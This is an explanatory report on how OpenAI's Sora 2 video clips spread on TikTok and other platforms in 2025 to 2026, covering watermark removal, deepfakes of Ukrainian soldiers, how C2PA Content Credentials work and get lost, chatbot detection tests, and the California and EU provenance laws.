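# Sora 2 videos on TikTok in 2025 and the removal of OpenAI's watermarks

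## The launch of Sora 2 and the spread of its clips to TikTok

Sora 2 was an artificial intelligence (AI) model that generated short videos with sound from a written description. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released it on 30 September 2025 together with a social app, also named Sora, for making and sharing the clips. Within a week, people were posting Sora clips on TikTok, some without OpenAI's watermark. By November, some clips were passing as footage from the war in Ukraine. OpenAI shut down the app on 26 April 2026.

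### The app and OpenAI's promises

Sora 2 was a clear advance on the first Sora, from February 2024. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) gives the example of a missed basketball shot. Older models might make the ball jump to the hoop anyway, while in Sora 2 it bounced off the backboard. Errors like the jumping ball had helped viewers spot generated videos.

At first the app was available only by invitation, on iPhones in the United States and Canada. It was free, and subscribers to the paid plan ChatGPT Pro could also use a higher-quality version of the model on sora.com. Users could record their face and voice and then place themselves in a scene, or let friends do so. NPR (2025), the American public radio network, tried the app in its first days and found a feed of ten-second videos that looked and felt much like TikTok's. Despite the invitation requirement, the app was downloaded one million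 times in five days, according to *OpenAI's Sora* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. Outside developers got access on 6 October through an API, which lets other software call the model, according to TechInformed. OpenAI later dropped the invitation requirement for a limited time in several countries, including Japan, as BGR reported in *You Can Use OpenAI's Sora 2 On Your iPhone Right Now*.

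Users could download their clips and post them elsewhere, so OpenAI planned several ways to identify them. According to *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), every output would carry a visible watermark at launch, and every video would also contain C2PA metadata, a kind of signed record inside the file. OpenAI would also maintain internal image and audio search tools that could trace a video back to Sora "with high accuracy". The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), a safety document that OpenAI published the same day, applies the visible watermark to videos that users download from sora.com or the app, but does not mention one on clips that developers would make through the API.

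Provenance is information about where a media file came from and how someone made or changed it. Three marks could provide this information for a Sora clip on TikTok.

The visible watermark that OpenAI added to downloaded clips is the moving Sora logo, a small cloud with cartoon eyes.

Content Credentials are signed metadata that name the tool used to make a file. They are stored with the file, outside the picture, so viewers need software to see them. OpenAI also applied these, following the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), but one user's tests, reported in *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, found none in clips that had the visible logo. OpenAI acknowledges that platforms and editing tools can remove such metadata.

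TikTok's AI label is a notice beside a post that tells viewers the content is AI-generated. The person posting can switch it on, and TikTok can also add a label itself. According to the TikTok support page that *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) quotes, the creator label is only for content that AI completely generated or significantly edited.

OpenAI's search tools put no mark on a clip. They were internal, so they could help a person scrolling TikTok only if OpenAI ran a search and shared the result.

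### October 2025: the first clips on TikTok

A Sora 2 clip went viral on TikTok over the weekend of 4 and 5 October, less than a week after the launch. In it, a woman on a subway train proposes marriage to the stranger sitting next to her, and he accepts. By 7 October, when the technology news site 404 Media published *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*, one copy without a watermark had almost 5 million likes. Rachel Tobac, who runs the security company SocialProof Security, called the clip "stranger husband train" and told 404 Media that many commenters had written that they believed it.

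Tobac attributed the clip to Sora, but 404 Media reported no separate test of its origin. The attribution is plausible because websites that erased the logo within seconds were already easy to find, and the clip appeared just as people were rushing to try the app.

On 10 October NPR reported that Sora videos were "flooding" TikTok, Instagram Reels and other platforms. Sora was then the most-downloaded iPhone app, though new users still needed an invite code from a current user. NPR's *Sora gives deepfakes 'a publicist and a distribution deal.'* (2025) takes its title from a remark by Daisy Soderberg-Rivkin, a former trust and safety manager at TikTok, about what happens when a tool for making deepfakes (realistic fabricated footage, often of real people) comes with its own social feed. The invite codes limited who could make clips but not who could watch them, because anybody with a downloaded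 file could post it on TikTok, where the recommendation system might show it to millions of people who had never opened Sora.

### November 2025: the crying soldiers

The best-documented case began on an anonymous TikTok account, @fantomoko. In early November, as Russian troops closed in on Pokrovsk, a logistics hub in eastern Ukraine, the account was posting dozens of clips of men in Ukrainian uniform weeping in the back of military vehicles. *Videos of crying Ukrainian soldiers are fake* (2025), from Germany's international broadcaster DW, reports that most of the clips had only a few thousand views each, but two had passed 800,000, one had passed 1.5 million and the most popular had more than 2.1 million.

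In the clip that spread most widely, a young man says the army has mobilised him and is taking him to Chasiv Yar. He says he is only 23 and does not want to die. Ukraine's minimum conscription age is 25, and his helmet does not match the army's. A facial recognition search by DW led to Vladimir Ivanov, a streamer from St Petersburg who goes by Kussia88 and has over 1.3 million followers on the live-streaming site Twitch. Other clips on the account used the face of Aleksei Gubanov, a critic of Vladimir Putin who lives in New York. *How Sora-Generated Videos Are Used to Discredit Ukrainian Soldiers*, by the Georgian fact-checking group Myth Detector, names another Russian streamer, T2X2, among the people whose faces appeared in such videos.

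Gubanov told DW that someone had made the clips without his consent. Ivanov responded sarcastically and neither confirmed nor clearly denied involvement. According to the system card, OpenAI blocked videos of real people at launch unless they had agreed to the use of their likeness. The fact-checkers did not establish whether the creator of the Gubanov clips got past that block or added his face with another tool.

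Many of @fantomoko's clips still showed the Sora logo, according to *Fake video of Ukrainian soldier crying circulates online* by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. None of the fact-checkers reported a logo on the clip of the 23-year-old, so its link to Sora depends on other evidence. Sensity AI, a company that detects synthetic media, found that Sora had produced the account's videos and that someone had later removed the watermark, as Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien reported in *Viral video of crying Ukrainian soldier sent to front lines is fake* for Euronews. Kyiv Independent's *AI soldiers* reports that another detection tool, Hive Moderation, attributed both the picture and the sound to Sora. Such tools estimate a video's origin from its content alone and can be wrong, but two of them agreed and other clips on the account had the logo, so the attribution is fairly strong. OpenAI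 could probably have settled the matter with its internal search tools. It told the news agency AFP that it had investigated but gave no details.

Copies of the clip spread faster than corrections. The first posts on X date from 2 November, and a Russian-speaking user put the clip on Facebook the next day. The @fantomoko account was still online on 4 November, according to Myth Detector's *Video Fabrication Is Circulating, Falsely Showing a 23-Year-Old Ukrainian Soldier Crying*. It was gone by 6 November, when the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es published an analysis of 25 X posts about the clip, in at least 13 languages. Maldita.es' *The Ukrainian soldier who cries* (2025) reports that these posts had more than five million views in total, almost two million of them on a single Hungarian post. All 25 were still up, and 19 had no visible Community Note, a correction that X users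 can attach to misleading posts.

TikTok stamps an account's name on videos that people save from it, and fact-checkers used the name @fantomoko, still visible on the copies, to trace the clip to its source. But Maldita.es collected more than 15 replies in which Grok, the chatbot built into X, treated the clip as real, and one of them listed the "TikTok watermark" among the signs of authenticity.

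Some clips passed as real even with a visible watermark. On 5 November, an X user presented clips of Ukrainian soldiers surrendering in Pokrovsk as real although they showed an AI tool's watermark, as Malashenko found in *Sora Videos Of Ukrainian Soldiers Surrendering In Pokrovsk Do NOT Show Real-Life Events* (2025) for the fact-checking site Lead Stories. Myth Detector also found Facebook users who mistook clips with a Sora logo for genuine footage.

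NBC News examined a wider set of 21 fabricated soldier videos. According to Scroll.media's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Is Being Used to Create Anti-Ukrainian Deepfakes*, at least half had a small Sora logo, which was partly hidden in some cases, and in other videos a line of text covered it. All 21 had first appeared on TikTok or YouTube Shorts. All the TikTok copies were removed. YouTube removed one channel after NBC asked about it, but left up two other videos, with AI labels, because it judged that they broke no rule. Reposts kept circulating on Facebook and X, and neither company answered NBC's questions.

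TikTok was the quickest to act, but it removed the clips only after many people had seen them. AFP's *As Ukraine battles for key city, pro-Russian accounts wage AI war* reports that one of the deleted TikTok accounts had already drawn more than 300,000 likes and several million views. TikTok's spokesperson told NBC that, as of June 2025, the company had removed over 90% of rule-breaking content before anyone viewed it. That figure predates Sora 2 and covers violations of every kind, so it is weak evidence of how TikTok handled these videos. Deleting the clips from TikTok also left copies elsewhere, which AFP found on Instagram and Telegram, on the website of a Russian weekly and in a Serbian tabloid.

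Nobody has shown who was behind the clips. *Weeping soldiers, allegations of desertion* (2026), a report by the German-Austrian Digital Media Observatory (GADMO), describes how AFP's fact-checkers examined more than 70 accounts that shared such material in German, French, Polish and Slovak. They found a strong pro-Russian slant. A NewsGuard analyst told them the videos' similarity made coordination hard to rule out, but there was no clear evidence of it. She thought some of the people posting might simply have wanted the income that viral videos bring.

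### How many clips there were

No one seems to have published a count of Sora clips on TikTok, or the share that had lost their watermark. Claims that the clips were "flooding" TikTok are based on what reporters and fact-checkers saw. They independently found many clips, which is enough reason to believe that the clips were common, but not enough to estimate whether they made up one video in fifty or one in five thousand.

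None of the earlier social media audits described in *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) singles out Sora on TikTok. One of them, by the research group AI Forensics, found AI-generated material in roughly a quarter of the top search results for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok. It dates from June 2025, three months before Sora 2 came out, so TikTok's users were already seeing plenty of AI video from other tools. In May 2026, after the Sora app had closed, the video-editing company Kapwing sampled the videos that TikTok showed to new users and classed nearly 60% of them as AI "slop", or cheap mass-produced content. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* notes that Kapwing's staff made that judgment by eye and that the company has a commercial interest in human-made video.

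An outsider would struggle to work out what share of Sora clips lost their logo. Researchers can count the clips that show one, but they would also need the total, which includes clips that no longer show where they came from. 404 Media's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* covered accounts on TikTok and X that posted such videos from mid-October, but could not establish whether the unmarked ones came from Sora or another generator. NBC's sample does not yield a removal rate either, because its journalists picked the 21 videos for their subject, and other tools may have made some of those without a logo. OpenAI was in a much better position to estimate the share because it had search tools and records of what users generated, but it does not appear to have published an estimate.

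### The closure of Sora

On 23 March 2026 OpenAI published *Creating with Sora safely*, a revised account of its safeguards. At launch the company had promised a visible watermark on all outputs, but it now said that "many outputs" carried one. It still promised C2PA metadata in every video.

The next day OpenAI announced in a brief social media message that it was closing Sora altogether, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). The company said it wanted to concentrate its staff and computing power on fewer things. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) adds that Sora used a lot of that computing power and that its downloads had dropped 45% by January. A planned deal with Disney, which was to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, ended before any money changed hands.

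Sora's website and app stopped working on 26 April 2026, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the end date for the API. OpenAI also said in the notice that it would permanently delete users' Sora data after any final export period. The notice does not mention the internal search tools, so it is unclear whether OpenAI can still trace an old clip back to Sora.

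Old clips still turn up. On 27 August 2026, four months after the app closed, an account on X posted the video of the crying 23-year-old again, with a German caption about rich Ukrainians who buy their way out of the war. Malashenko (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Real Ukrainian Soldier Crying And Begging For Help*, traced the clip to the same deleted TikTok account.

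## The visible watermark: what it told viewers and how it was lost

The visible watermark was a moving logo with the word "Sora" beside it. It was part of the picture, so viewers needed no software to read it, and it survived anything that left the picture intact, such as a repost on another platform or a phone screen recording.

The visible watermark could not prove where a clip came from. It had no verifiable signature, and anyone with a video editor could cover it or paste a copy onto genuine footage. A clip with the logo probably did come from Sora, since most people who cared about the logo wanted to remove it, but viewers could not tell from a missing logo whether a clip was made with Sora.

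The logo also named a product, which is less clear than a notice that the video is AI-generated. NewsGuard pointed out in October 2025 that the mark worked only for viewers who understood what it meant. Someone who had never heard of Sora might mistake it for a channel name.

### How clips came to have no logo

By 7 October 2025, a week after the launch, about half a dozen websites offered to erase the logo, and a search for "sora watermark" on any social media site led to them. 404 Media uploaded clips to three of these sites, and all three removed the logo cleanly within seconds. Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies manipulated images, told 404 Media that this was predictable. Earlier AI models had also put visible marks on their output, and each time someone released a way to remove them within hours.

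Removing the watermark sometimes left traces. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos on TikTok and YouTube, advised people to look for a "spongy block" where the logo had been, according to Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can*. He also said some services were nearly perfect, especially on simple videos. NewsGuard tried one free service, which took about four minutes and left slight blurring that an unsuspecting viewer could miss. These were small trials, and nobody seems to have measured how often removal fails or leaves a visible patch.

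Other people hid the logo by hand. Cropping one edge of the picture was not enough because the logo moved, but a blur or a line of text could cover it, as in some of the Ukrainian soldier videos. In the New York Times article *A.I. Videos Have Flooded Social Media. No One Was Ready*, Myers and Thompson (2025) mention another clip from a Russian disinformation campaign, about a corruption scandal in Ukraine's leadership, on which someone had crudely obscured the watermarks.

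Some Sora videos never had a visible watermark. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that the version of Sora for software developers added neither the watermark nor Content Credentials. According to OpenAI documentation cited in the article, Pro subscribers could also download some videos without the watermark. Axios wrote on 12 October that Sora 2 Pro videos had no watermark, but the Post's "some" is probably more accurate because it comes from the documentation.

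These clips never carried the logo, so they had no blurred patch where it had been removed. Carrasco told Axios that Sora 2 Pro videos were also of much higher quality, and guessed that 90% of people would not recognise a really good one as AI-generated on first watch. If Carrasco was right, OpenAI was leaving the logo off some of the clips where viewers most needed it.

OpenAI's promise to watermark every output may still have been true at launch, because developers didn't get access until six days later. According to the Post, the company also suggested that it might drop the logo in the future.

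For most unmarked clips on TikTok, an outsider cannot tell whether someone erased the logo or OpenAI never added one. A clip's date occasionally narrows the possibilities. The "stranger husband train" clip went viral on the weekend before developers got access, so the copy without a logo probably came from a removal service or a Pro subscriber's download.

### Whether viewers noticed the logo

The largest published count of viewers' reactions covers a TikTok video from October 2025 that had lost most of its logo. In it, a television reporter seems to interview a woman about selling food stamps, a form of American food aid, for cash. Myers and Thompson analysed the responses of more than 3,000 commenters and found that nearly two-thirds reacted as if the interview were real. Hundreds called the woman a criminal, some in openly racist terms.

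A Sora logo showed briefly in the top left corner of that clip before a blur covered it, apparently because the uploader had used a removal tool. The uploader ended the caption with the hashtag #AI, and below it was TikTok's AI label, which the uploader had probably switched on. Myers and Thompson thought all of these clues were easy to miss.

The two-thirds figure therefore does not measure how people react to a logo that stays in view. It is also rough, because the reporters used AI tools to help sort the comments and could not tell whether fake accounts had written some of them. Commenters may also be more easily fooled, or just angrier, than the much larger number of people who watch without commenting.

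A clip from India, in which a man on a street appears to cook biryani rice with water from a gutter, is a better example of a logo that failed to inform people. The video had a Sora watermark, and its creator said on TikTok that it was AI-generated. Accounts on X and Facebook still shared it widely and commented on it as if it were real. Myers and Thompson took the example from a *Foreign Affairs* article by James P. Rubin and Darjan Vujica, two former State Department officials, about AI videos that inflame religious and political conflict. The comments are therefore hard to interpret, because some accounts may have missed the logo, while others may have seen it and pretended not to because the clip made Muslims look bad.

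NewsGuard found three more Sora clips that went viral with the logo still visible. They supposedly showed police detaining and pepper-spraying antifa protesters in early October, and drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok. Many users appeared to believe them, though NewsGuard did not count how many.

These cases show that some people can believe a clip despite the logo, or at least act as if they do. They do not show what share of viewers noticed the logo, because people who recognise a fake often just keep scrolling. Myers and Thompson suggest that users scrolling quickly through videos on a phone could easily miss a small logo. Sam Gregory, who directs the human rights organisation Witness, told them it was unrealistic to expect individuals to be vigilant when their whole feed required it.

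A plainer notice might inform viewers better than Sora's moving logo. According to The Washington Post, Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labelling content as AI-generated was effective at informing people that it was fake. Their finding concerns labels in general, so it does not show that a moving product logo works equally well.

Viewers may be influenced by a video even when they know it is fake. In the experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, deepfakes kept some of their influence on people's judgments of whether a man was guilty of a crime, despite the warnings. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, a study of 100 people, participants who first watched clearly disclosed AI videos were more doubtful about the human-made videos that followed than participants who had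 seen only human-made ones. A watermark that everybody noticed would probably not prevent either effect.

### What people and chatbots could tell without it

The logo's value also depends on how well people can spot AI-generated videos without it. Farid and his colleagues asked people to tell real videos from AI-generated ones, including some from Sora. Farid told NPR that participants were right about 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing (Brumfiel, 2026, *OpenAI's Sora app may be going away*). They did worse on the real videos than on the fakes. Farid said this was because viewers can confirm that a video is real only by finding nothing wrong with it, which they do not find reassuring.

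A larger study found a lower figure. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tested 973 American adults in November 2025. Each person watched 18 silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them human-made and half from Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney. On average, participants classified 62.5% correctly and were about 64% certain, so as a group they were not very overconfident. But overconfident participants were more willing to share the videos with family and friends.

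People may be even worse at recognising AI-generated clips made from a text description alone, which is how many people made Sora videos. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 clips to 87 people, who recognised 43% of the text-to-video clips as AI-generated and 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still image. None of the clips came from Sora, so the 43% is only a rough guide for Sora videos.

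The results differ partly because the researchers chose different videos, but they all suggest that without a logo, viewers had few clues that a video was AI-generated. A logo they noticed and understood could therefore have helped a great deal. To measure that help directly, researchers would have to show people the same clips with and without the logo.

NewsGuard tested whether chatbots could identify Sora videos as AI-generated with and without the visible watermark. Many people now ask chatbots whether a video is real, as X users asked Grok about the crying soldier. For *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), NewsGuard's analysts used Sora to make 20 videos presenting false claims. They removed the watermark from a copy of each with a free online tool, then uploaded both versions to Grok, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. They asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about every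 video, which made 40 prompts per chatbot for each version. A chatbot failed if it treated the video as real, denied that AI had made it or declined to answer.

| Chatbot | Failures without the logo | Failures with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

The same videos appear in both columns, so the logo very likely accounts for most of the difference. In most tests of the marked versions, the chatbots cited the logo as evidence that the video was AI-generated. The logo also seemed to prompt them to search more thoroughly for fact checks of the claim. In one of its failures, Grok described a marked clip about Pakistan sending fighter jets to Iran as a segment from "Sora News", an organisation that does not exist.

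All 20 videos in the test were fake, however, so the results do not show how often the three chatbots would have rejected genuine footage. A chatbot that called every video AI-generated would have had a perfect score. The results also cover only the versions available in January 2026. The Decoder guessed in *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* that these were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

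The chatbots rarely told users that they could not detect AI-generated content. ChatGPT did so in only 2.5% of the tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix confirmed to Chomnalez and Marchl that ChatGPT could not detect such content.

Gemini did much better on Google's own images. The analysts removed the visible marks from five pictures made with Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, and Gemini identified all five as AI-generated. Google also puts an invisible watermark called SynthID in such images, which only detection software can read. The result suggests that software can still identify a file as AI-generated after its visible mark is gone, though the sample was very small and included no videos.

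### Whether the watermark was worth having

Farid and Rachel Tobac, the security executive who had drawn attention to the subway clip, both told 404 Media that easy removal was no reason to stop using watermarks. Tobac called them "the bare minimum". She did not expect them to stop people determined to trick others, and thought AI companies and social media platforms would also have to detect and label such videos when someone uploaded them.

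There is good evidence that many people left the logo on. In late November, CFJC Today's *How Sora's AI videos made going viral easy* (2025), a fact check by the Canadian Press, noted that many of the gripping videos filling social media feeds still had it. At least half of the soldier videos that NBC News examined had it too. Fact-checkers could use the logo to link a clip to Sora, and it made a large difference to the chatbots. It may therefore have been more useful to people already checking a video than to people just watching TikTok.

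However, removing the logo took little effort. Once a free website could do it in seconds, a careless poster could remove it as easily as a professional propagandist. Not everyone who removed it wanted to deceive viewers. The uploader of the food stamp video apparently blurred the logo and then added an #AI hashtag. Some people may have just found the logo ugly.

A watermark could also do harm if viewers learned to expect one and took unmarked videos for real. Studies of human viewers offer little support for this so far. Farid's participants were more likely to misjudge real videos than fake ones, and those of Xue and colleagues had almost no overall tendency to favour either answer. But neither result comes from people who had come to rely on a logo.

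OpenAI told Myers and Thompson that Sora was one of dozens of similar tools, many without safeguards, and that tackling deceptive videos required "an ecosystem-wide effort". Farid partly agreed. He told 404 Media that OpenAI was decent at using watermarks and other safeguards, but that someone else would sooner or later release a model without them.

This argument does not cover the clips that OpenAI supplied without a logo. The company did not control the removal websites, but it decided what Pro subscribers could download and what developers received. When NewsGuard asked about how easy the watermark was to remove, Felix listed OpenAI's safeguards but did not address the question.

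OpenAI could also have done more within its own products. It had internal search tools, yet ChatGPT failed to identify Sora clips without a logo in 37 of NewsGuard's 40 tests. Connecting those tools to ChatGPT might have been expensive or open to abuse, but it would not have required help from TikTok or a rival AI company.

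## Content Credentials: how the signed metadata works and where it disappeared

People had to remove the Sora logo deliberately, but ordinary copying and uploading could strip a clip's Content Credentials. While a clip still had its credentials, they were much better evidence of its origin than the logo, because only OpenAI could sign a file as OpenAI.

### How the signature works

C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification sets out the technical rules for recording where a file came from. C2PA calls the record attached to a file a manifest. It contains assertions, which are statements about the file, such as which tool made it. For a Sora clip, the most important assertion is that the video is AI-generated. OpenAI states this using a term from a standard vocabulary by IPTC, a technical standards body for the news industry.

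The manifest also contains hashes, which are short strings of characters that software calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing even one byte gives a different one. One hash covers the video and others cover the assertions. The software that makes the file gathers these hashes into a list, which C2PA calls the claim, and signs the list with a secret key. A certificate connects the key to the issuer's name. According to C2PA (2025), the certificates follow X.509, a standard that websites also use to prove their identity to browsers.

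Suppose someone wants a Sora clip to pass as phone footage. If they edit the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. If they change the assertion from "AI-generated" to "recorded by a camera", the hash of that assertion changes and OpenAI's signature fails. They could sign a new manifest themselves, but not as OpenAI, and checking software would look for their certificate on a list of trusted issuers. C2PA keeps that list separate from the specification, according to ImgKey, an anonymous website about the standard. The hash also stops people from moving OpenAI's credentials onto a genuine video.

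However, this design doesn't prevent anyone from deleting the manifest, which is a block of data inside the video file. The video plays just as well without it, but software then has no hash to compare and no signature to check. The file looks like one that never had credentials, so missing credentials don't show where a video came from.

OpenAI acknowledges in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that uploads, downloads, resizing, format changes and screenshots can destroy metadata. The same post introduces a public checking tool, which gives no definite answer when it finds no signal.

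According to OpenAI's help page on provenance, its signals contain no details about the user or the prompt, even when they are intact. Credentials on the videos of crying soldiers could have confirmed that the videos came from Sora, but probably not who made them.

C2PA also provides a way to recover lost credentials. The issuer can keep a copy of the manifest in a registry and link it to an invisible watermark or to a fingerprint calculated from how the content looks. Both can survive some changes that destroy metadata. But ImgKey notes that recovery is only partial and works only if somebody searches the registry. OpenAI's launch statement for Sora did not mention a registry.

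### What a platform can do with credentials

A platform that receives a file with credentials can read them, use them to label the post automatically, show them to viewers, and keep them in the copy it serves. It can do some of these without the others. For example, TikTok could read the credentials during upload, label the post, and then discard them. TikTok viewers would learn that the video was AI-generated, but anyone who saved the clip would get a file with no record of that. A platform could also keep the credentials without displaying anything, which would help only people with software to check them.

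Platforms usually compress uploaded videos, which changes the bytes that the hash covers. If TikTok copied OpenAI's manifest into the compressed file, the hash would no longer match. To keep the credentials valid, TikTok would have to add its own manifest that recorded the change and referred back to OpenAI's.

The standard supports such additions, but C2PA's guidance warns that creating a manifest is "not a lightweight operation" and recommends doing it as rarely as possible. That could be a substantial burden for a platform as large as TikTok. But Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told the online publication Indicator that platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and needed only the will to make it a priority.

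### The Washington Post's test

In October 2025, about three weeks after Sora 2 came out, Washington Post reporters generated one video with Sora to test how social platforms handled its Content Credentials. They confirmed that the file's credentials included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI", then posted the video on eight platforms, including TikTok, using the default settings for a new post.

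None of the eight platforms kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube gave any notice that the video was not real. Its label, "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI and appeared in the description, where viewers had to click to see it.

TikTok, Meta, Snapchat, X and OpenAI did not respond to the Post's request for comment. Google spokesperson Christa Muldoon said the company recognised adoption would "take time". Google, Meta and LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, already sat on the steering committee of the coalition behind the standard. TikTok was a general member and had promised in 2024 to use credentials to label AI-generated video.

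The Post's single clip shows that all eight platforms could lose the data under default settings. They probably did so routinely, because platforms process uploads automatically and the Post reported nothing unusual about its file. The test is much weaker evidence of how often platforms label Sora clips, since a platform might label most of them and miss this one. The reporters also could not see whether TikTok read the credentials before discarding them.

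The results also date from a single month. In March 2026, Indicator found that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all the OpenAI images and videos in its own test, according to IPTC.

Weatherbed's *Sora is showing us how broken deepfake detection is* describes a TikTok video that looks like security camera footage of a man catching a baby who has fallen from a window. The video had almost two million views and what appeared to be a blurred Sora logo, but no visible AI label from TikTok. Thousands of commenters were debating whether it was real.

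To check a video's credentials, viewers had to save it and upload it to a checking website, or install a browser extension. Neither method would have found any credentials if TikTok had removed the data, as it did in the Post's test.

### Whether every Sora file had credentials

The Post found credentials in its original file, but it is disputed whether all Sora files had them, as OpenAI claimed at launch.

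A user of the online forum LessWrong got a different result, described in *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*. The user downloaded videos from Sora's website on a Windows computer, some time between the launch and the app's closure in April 2026. Two official checking tools found no credentials in a clip with the visible logo. The user did find them in a clip without the logo, which only Pro subscribers could download. If this was generally true, most users received files with no credentials, and anyone who then erased the logo had a file with neither mark.

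In December 2025, OpenAI described its practice more narrowly in a statement for *Can we even trust videos anymore?*, a programme from the Boston public radio station WBUR. It said that Sora included watermarks and C2PA metadata "on downloaded videos".

The Decoder then found that Sora's download button kept the credentials, but right-clicking on the video and choosing "Save as" gave a file without any. The test dates from around 24 January 2026, when OpenAI issued the credentials in the downloaded file. In March 2026 OpenAI repeated its original claim.

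The test results could all be correct. OpenAI may have added credentials only when a user pressed the download button, while right-clicking saved the copy playing on the website. That would fit The Decoder's result and the statement to WBUR. It would explain the LessWrong result only if the author had saved the clip that had the logo some other way, which is a guess.

OpenAI's system may also have signed the video first and then lost the credentials when it made a new file to add the logo. Or OpenAI could have changed its process between the tests. Neither the Post nor The Decoder specified whether its signed file had a visible logo, so their results do not directly contradict the result reported on LessWrong.

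OpenAI's claim about "all" videos was too broad, because the developer version added no credentials. In November 2026, OpenAI's help page still listed sora-2 among the models whose API output lacked the company's provenance signals.

To settle the remaining question, someone would have had to save the same clip by each method from both a free and a Pro account. Nobody can do that now that Sora has closed, but people who kept their original downloads could still check them.

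### One clip's path from Sora to X

Suppose a free user makes a Sora clip of a flooded subway station. The user trims it and posts it on TikTok, and someone else saves the TikTok version and reposts it on X. The table shows which marks could survive, assuming nobody deliberately removes the logo.

| Step | Sora logo | Content Credentials | TikTok's AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Not yet in a downloaded file | Perhaps not yet added | None |
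| Download | Present | Present if OpenAI added them and the method of saving kept them | None |
| Editing | Survives a trim | Survive only if the editor supports C2PA | None |
| Upload to TikTok | Survives | TikTok can read any that remain, but probably drops them from the copy it serves | Possible |
| Repost on X | Survives | Probably none left for X to read | Stays behind on TikTok |

Whether the credentials survive editing depends on the software. An editor that supports C2PA can keep OpenAI's manifest and add one recording the trim. An editor without that support will usually export a new file with no credentials. A website that erases the logo also has to produce a new file, so it probably removes the credentials too, even if the user doesn't know they exist.

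If the user uploads the original download without trimming it, TikTok may receive OpenAI's signed statement that the video is AI-generated, and can then label the post automatically. Without credentials, TikTok has to rely on a creator disclosure, another mark or a detection model.

When the second person saves the clip from TikTok, the saved file doesn't include the AI label, which TikTok shows beside the post. The file does include the Sora logo and the account name that TikTok stamps on saved videos. But the copy uploaded to X probably has no credentials, so even perfect C2PA support on X would not help. The logo is therefore the OpenAI mark most likely to reach X's users, even though it is much easier to fake than a signature.

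### OpenAI's internal tracing tools

OpenAI might still have been able to identify the clip on X with its internal search tools, which presumably compared a video with the company's own records. Such tools could work even on a file that had lost both the logo and the credentials.

Fact-checkers could not run a suspicious TikTok video through OpenAI's tools, and outsiders could not test their accuracy. The launch statement gave no error rate. OpenAI still described the tools as internal in March 2026.

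The Post described the system as a detector for invisible markers embedded in the videos. In its launch statement, OpenAI promised "invisible provenance signals", but its only examples were the C2PA metadata and the search tools. When OpenAI began putting Google's SynthID watermark in images in May 2026, it mentioned two earlier kinds of watermark, the visible ones in Sora and an audio one in its speech tool Voice Engine. Sora clips therefore probably had no invisible watermark, although OpenAI does not appear to have ruled one out.

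OpenAI's public checking tool arrived that same month, after the Sora app had closed. It began with images and later covered audio and PDFs. As of November 2026 it did not accept video, so people could not use it to check old Sora clips.

### Legal duties in California and the European Union

From 1 January 2027, California will restrict platforms from removing provenance data. The state's AI Transparency Act originally covered companies that make AI generators. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), which became law on 13 October 2025, extended it to large online platforms, including social media platforms that, like TikTok, have more than two million unique monthly users.

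California revised the platform rules on 30 September 2026, before they took effect. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a large platform must:

- detect whether the content it distributes has provenance data;
- tell users clearly whether that data identifies the content as AI-generated or as recorded by a camera or other device, and name the AI system or device;
- let users inspect the data on the platform, through a link or by downloading it;
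- avoid knowingly stripping the data or a digital signature from content that people upload to, distribute on or download from the platform, to the extent technically feasible.

The 2025 version's ban on stripping data did not specifically mention downloads. The revised ban applies when someone saves a clip from TikTok to repost it elsewhere.

The duties apply only to data that complies or works with widely adopted specifications, which very likely include C2PA. The phrase "technically feasible" leaves room for dispute over whether a platform can preserve credentials when it compresses a video. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The state's Attorney General and other public lawyers can sue to collect it. But the law cannot restore credentials that a file lost before it reached the platform.

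California's rules for the makers of AI generators took effect on 2 August 2026, after the Sora app had closed. A company whose generator has over one million monthly users must offer a free tool that detects the generator's output. It must also put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio the generator produces, and as far as is technically feasible, that disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove.

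The European Union's AI Act focuses on the companies that make AI generators and the people who use them professionally. Under *Art. 50 AI Act*, providers must mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable form that is as robust as technically feasible. The article took effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. OpenAI had scheduled the end of Sora's API for 24 September, so Sora 2 was due to be discontinued before the deadline.

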